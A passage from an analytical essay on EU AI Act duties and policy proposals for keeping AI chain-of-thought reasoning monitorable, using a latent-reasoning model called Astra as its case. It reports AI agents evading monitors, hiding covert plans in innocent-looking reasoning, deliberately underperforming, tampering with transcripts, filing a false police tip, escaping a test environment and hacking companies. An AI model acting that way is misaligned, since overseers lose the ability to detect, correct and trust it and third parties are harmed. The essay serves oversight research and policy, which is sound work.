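None of the four articles expressly requires readable intermediate steps, and the better reading is that none implies such a requirement. The strongest argument for the opposite view rests on Articles 13 and 14, which both depend on people being able to interpret the output. A doctor who sees "standard dose" can interpret it in the sense of knowing what the words mean. But if interpreting the output also means knowing how the model arrived at it, a latent system does not comply with those two articles.

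The Act's wording favours the narrower meaning, because it repeatedly qualifies requirements with phrases such as "where applicable". Its introductory recitals, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, present transparency as a response to the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems. This suggests legislators expected opaque systems to reach the market and wanted buyers to be better informed about them, although a stricter regulator could cite the same words as a reason to discourage opacity.

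Under Article 14, people must be able to interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" could cause more trouble for latent systems. If it means available for this system, the maker of a latent model with few tools has little to provide. If it means available on the market, an authority could ask why the maker chose a latent model when a readable one would have done the job. The Commission has to publish guidelines on these articles, and standards bodies are still working on the technical details, so makers can't yet be sure which meaning will prevail.

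Supervisors can also demand explanations, but companies may not have them. The omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, order companies to provide access to certain AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including medical devices and many systems provided by financial institutions. A company that doesn't know why its latent model produced an answer could hand over the model and its test results, but the AI Office's experts would then face the decoding problems described earlier.

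### The timetable after the omnibus

The new dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities for the delay.

| Duties | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
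| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged on paper |
| Articles 12–14, credit scoring and other Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12–14, medical devices and other Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as August 2026. It postponed only three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But one of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant refused today would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

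If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system, such as a latent credit model, on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same model. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The omnibus doesn't settle whether raising a looped model's loop count is a significant design change.

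The duties themselves may change for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and in those cases it may limit duties such as logging and oversight.

### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties that don't depend on how customers use the models. When a company builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model, the model's supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply. For a latent model, the maker of a dosing tool might ask for the loop count or access to hidden states.

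Makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), an opinion article, says that signing creates a presumption of compliance. The omnibus's recitals contradict this, describing the legal effect of such codes as limited, though companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

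The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. Under Measure 7.5, the report must cover material changes in the risk landscape. Examples include information on whether safety measures still work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans", and a summary of any new architecture that materially improves capability or efficiency. A company that switched to continuous thoughts could therefore have to report both the new architecture and the loss of readable reasoning.

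Three other provisions matter for latent reasoning:

- **Timing.** The AI Office may let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version without delay. That version has to include the Measure 7.5 information and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable.
- **Later changes.** A company must update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in capability from an "increase in inference compute", which could cover a higher loop count. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release.
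- **Incidents.** After a serious incident, the company must report the outputs that led to it and the factors that contributed to those outputs. Without written reasoning, those factors will often be harder to establish.

This addresses the loss of readable chains of thought much more directly than anything in the high-risk articles, but it only requires companies to report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one possible safety measure. A company can choose others, tell the AI Office that its new model writes nothing readable, and argue that the risks are acceptable anyway. The phrase "less legible" also doesn't quite fit a chain that is short or empty, though the wider duty to report on the effectiveness of safety measures should cover it.

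### What is known about Astra

OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to TNW, and in July 2026 it described how its safety work aligns with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). As a signatory, it owed the AI Office a Model Report when it released Astra in Europe. If the release was on 3 September and the Office allowed the full delay, the complete report was due by 24 September.

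No public source appears to show when OpenAI delivered the report or what it contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on monitorability, so the company had the relevant findings ready and little reason to leave them out of the report. The AI Office may also know more than the public about Astra's looped layers, because the code requires a high-level description of a model's architecture and how it differs from the company's other models.

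The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW observes that when a model stops reasoning in text, only its inputs and outputs remain. From Astra's samples, the AI Office could see what the model did but have less evidence of why than it would from an earlier model's samples.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the AI Office could not have tested Astra under its own powers before the release, because those powers begin only when a model is on the market. Since August the Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request corrective measures. It has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU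 AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office sent the requests after finding the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

Martino Lena uses Astra to show how much the code leaves companies to decide. OpenAI released the model despite the decline in monitorability, relied on its good behaviour as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further decline. She regards this as a value judgement that better science alone can't settle. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in development where companies make such judgements, so that the office can compare and challenge their choices. The list would make OpenAI's choice easier to see, but OpenAI would still decide how much monitorability to give up, because her proposal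 deliberately sets no minimum.

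## Proposals to keep reasoning readable

Most proposals for keeping reasoning readable let the developer decide how much readability to give up. They would change what the developer measures, who checks the results and how much outsiders learn about them.

### Measuring before deciding

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when training and deploying models. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the decline. A developer that chose an architecture whose reasoning nobody could monitor would record that decision in the system card. A developer might also accept a small loss of monitorability to use a training method that made the model much better behaved.

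Korbak and colleagues set no minimum level of readability in their paper because they worried that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. Companies would pay for the evaluations, but they could choose how much performance to give up to keep reasoning readable.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that companies give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitoring detects, and how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

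The Frontier Model Forum said in January 2026 that, all else equal, it wants developers to choose architectures that need written steps for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. As an example, it says a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. That case is easy because the gain is small. Developers consider looped layers because they expect them to really improve performance or reduce cost, so all else is seldom equal, and the forum doesn't say how large a gain would justify the loss of legibility.

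### Verified reports on architecture

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for reports that outsiders could trust. Companies would regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable step. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as products, including any general-purpose model at least as good as the best public one of six months earlier. A company can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage than after building its next product on it.

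An independent evaluator would verify the figures but might not need to see the designs. It could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Companies would also disclose whether their AI agents exchange hidden states, because such exchanges can carry a lot of information while adding little depth.

Redwood also wants companies to share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests. In one such test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then fine-tune it to complete the harmful task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. They fine-tune the model because it might deliberately do badly if it were only given an instruction. Finally, each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability and give some indication of how much it invests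 in architectures that allow more latent reasoning.

Redwood considers these disclosures worth making even though they would reveal some trade secrets. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is more wary. In remarks quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, he objected to press reports about frontier methods because they help the methods spread. His objection is stronger against publishing how much a company invests in a particular kind of design than against giving a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. A competitor can't learn how to build anything from the phrase "three times as deep".

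### Best practice and accountability

The British government has chosen a voluntary approach. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, though the institute says it isn't seeking to mandate anything. It is also concerned about risks that emerge during development, before any product exists. The programme follows *Loss of Oversight*, a May report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might change.

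A voluntary programme places little burden or pressure on companies. But the institute also tests models before release, and its tests produced the 30.9-minute figure for what Astra can do without written steps.

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue for readable reasoning on the grounds that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They say companies shouldn't make their systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. The article opens with incidents that autonomous agents caused in 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

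A log of the agent's actions would show when it sent the false tip and what the tip said, but not why the agent sent it. The agent might have believed the tip, invented it to finish a task, or followed an instruction planted in something it read. The developer would need a different fix in each case, and different people might be responsible. Even an incomplete chain of thought could help distinguish these explanations.

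Investigators have already relied on such evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, said latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. He argued that the agents that tampered with their transcripts could have built an elaborate false account of events if they had had more room for unwritten reasoning.

However, accountability doesn't always depend on knowing an agent's reasons. A law could make a company pay for damage its agent caused without anyone having to show why the agent caused it. O'Keefe and Winter's argument seems strongest where someone has to establish fault or prevent another incident, because knowing what the agent did isn't enough for either.

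### How Astra would have fared

If every major company had agreed in 2025 not to build a model more than twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra would have been within the limit, by Pachocki's account. But its measured no-CoT time horizon was about 8.6 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a depth limit alone would not have prevented this increase.

A limit set relative to the previous model, Sol, might have raised an alarm, since Astra could be considerably deeper. But training also affects how much of its depth a model uses. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that a model with Astra's general capability would have a horizon of five to nine minutes. The measured horizon was roughly three to six times that, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the excess came from the architecture.

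The other proposals would have had mixed results. OpenAI did much of what Korbak and colleagues asked. It evaluated Astra's monitorability, reported the decline in the system card and discussed what it meant, then released the model. Astra also arguably satisfies the Frontier Model Forum's preference, since it still needs written steps for long problems.

Redwood Research suggests an additional review when a new design significantly increases depth. Astra might not have triggered that review, but the regular reviews would have covered it. Redwood also proposes directly measuring what models can do without writing down their steps, which would have been much more likely to expose the change.

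OpenAI has since made its own commitment in the system card, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well aligned. The card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model crosses it.

### Limiting unwritten reasoning directly

A company could instead limit what its models can do without writing. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, provides a rationale for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Schulz's has two parts:

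1. The model has no dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought.
2. If a chain of thought gives it dangerous capabilities, a monitor reading the chain can detect them.

A limit on unwritten reasoning would turn the first part into a rule. For example, a company might agree not to use a model as an autonomous agent if its no-CoT time horizon exceeded 10 minutes. Astra would exceed that limit, because even the low end of the independent estimate is 15 minutes. With a limit of 20 minutes, whether Astra qualified would depend on whose estimate the company used.

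In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A limit on unwritten reasoning could be part of that documentation, and would let a company stop training before it had a finished model to sell.

Redwood proposes a relative measure that compares a model's scores with and without written reasoning on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Suppose past models gained 8 points without written reasoning for every 10 they gained overall. If a new architecture added 10 points overall but 20 without written reasoning, 12 more than the trend predicts, that would suggest it was moving reasoning out of the text. This measure might have singled out Astra. But a company could stay on the historical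 trend until its models wrote almost nothing, so the measure would need an absolute limit as well.

Either measure could be misleading, because memorised test problems would raise the score and deliberate underperformance would lower it. A company that wanted to pass would also have little reason to bring out its model's full ability, so Redwood wants evaluators to fine-tune models substantially before measuring them.

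The UK institute's figure comes from competition mathematics, but an overseer is more worried about a model's ability to sabotage work or evade a monitor. Redwood would ideally measure those skills directly. A model's mathematics score could rise without much change in them, or stay flat while they improved.

A harder problem is that a model can write down the innocent parts of a harmful plan. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares such a model to a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook. He can still use it for train schedules and the price of eggs, as long as he keeps the purpose in his head. A 10-minute horizon therefore limits only the part of a covert plan that the model has to keep out of the text, and for some plans that part may be small. OpenAI's monitor always caught Astra doing secret mathematics, but there the calculation itself was the forbidden task. In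 a covert plan, most of the calculations might look like ordinary work.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a way to slow development until monitoring catches up. Companies would compare their models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and no company would cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures back to GPT-3.5, although these help competitors see where the company stands.

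Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much capability perplexity can fail to reflect. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The last column is Anthropic's capability index.

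| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, they would have had to stop before GPT-4.5 but could have built the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Perplexity then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, so a limit would probably have more effect now than in 2024.

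Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that it might not hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

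Kaplan also argues that companies could shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train or evaluate it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model. A regulator would therefore have to check how each company measured perplexity. Companies measure it on different data, so for now outsiders can compare the shapes of their perplexity curves but not the levels.

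The proposal matters for readable reasoning because lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning. If better prediction causes the increase, a limit would slow it, though perhaps not enough. draganover fitted the relationship without Astra, because including it would pull the line towards it and make it look more typical. Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the resulting line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Architecture may explain part of these very large gaps. draganover concludes that companies probably can't stop the growth of unwritten reasoning without halting improvements in perplexity, and that even this wouldn't be enough.

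Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that this training can also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A limit might therefore slow the growth of what models can do without writing down their steps, but make them better at controlling what they write.

OpenAI's own records show that effort can easily shift from one class of model to another. In August, the company restricted Astra to more secure computers. The computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent within a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

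Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to what the readability proposals are meant to protect, but it is much harder to measure than perplexity, for the same reasons that a no-CoT horizon is unreliable.

### Efficiency and competitors

The easiest remedy would be to tell a model to show its work. OpenAI tried prompting Astra to be easier to monitor, and it didn't seem able to comply, although it could make itself harder to monitor when asked. Companies will probably need a method that takes more effort to keep reasoning readable.

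Longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, but each extra token takes time and computing power. The Next Web reports that safety monitoring already adds 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing costs. A company that gave up heavy looping would lose fairly little at present, since extra loops have so far brought modest gains. Giving up better pretraining would be a much greater loss, because pretraining improves almost everything a model does. Companies could therefore accept architectural limits more easily, but these would leave much of the decline in place. Limits on pretraining would address more of it, but companies may refuse them.

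Developers are especially likely to refuse to keep reasoning readable if their competitors refuse too. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and then at OpenAI, called for the leading companies to commit jointly to never training a large recurrent model that nobody can monitor. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that it may limit irresponsible developers as well, since nobody wants to use an unreliable system. That seems optimistic, because customers who quickly notice when a model fails at a task may never notice a covert action.

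Verification would help with this problem. A verified depth figure, for example, could have quickly settled the argument over the first reports about Astra. But verification wouldn't bind a company that refused to take part, such as a foreign developer that releases its models for anyone to download. Pachocki wants governments to make safety standards mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them, but that would require international agreement.

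Achiam doubts that companies should organise around chains of thought, arguing that the method will eventually fail and that people will rely on it too much until then. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. Shavit has the better argument about what to preserve now, but Achiam's warning applies to any safety case that treats readable reasoning as permanent.

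### When readable reasoning misleads

Rules that reward readable reasoning could also produce text that reads well but is false. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model trained with a penalty for suspicious reasoning kept cheating, but its chain of thought looked innocent. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing them, because public attention would give companies a reason to clean them up. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and took no position on publication.

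This conflicts with accountability. If courts, hospitals or banks routinely judged a supplier by its model's reasoning, the supplier would have a strong incentive to make that reasoning sound lawful and careful. Giving investigators and auditors confidential access would weaken that incentive, since far fewer people would see the text, but some of it would remain if the supplier could lose a contract over a bad report.

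Companies can also apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes. This was at least the company's second such accident. A promise not to train a model's chain of thought therefore gives little assurance unless someone checks the training process.

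Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to train chains of thought without rewarding them for satisfying a monitor. Their method rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the chain

They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model was trained against a monitor, and it made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

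But a chain can predict an answer very well without revealing what caused it. Suppose a reader initially thinks four options are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the chain's argument for C is clear enough to make the reader sure of the answer, it provides both bits, whether or not it includes the professor's hint that led the model to C. Likewise, a lender's model could produce reasoning that always matched its refusals but never mentioned the postcode behind them.
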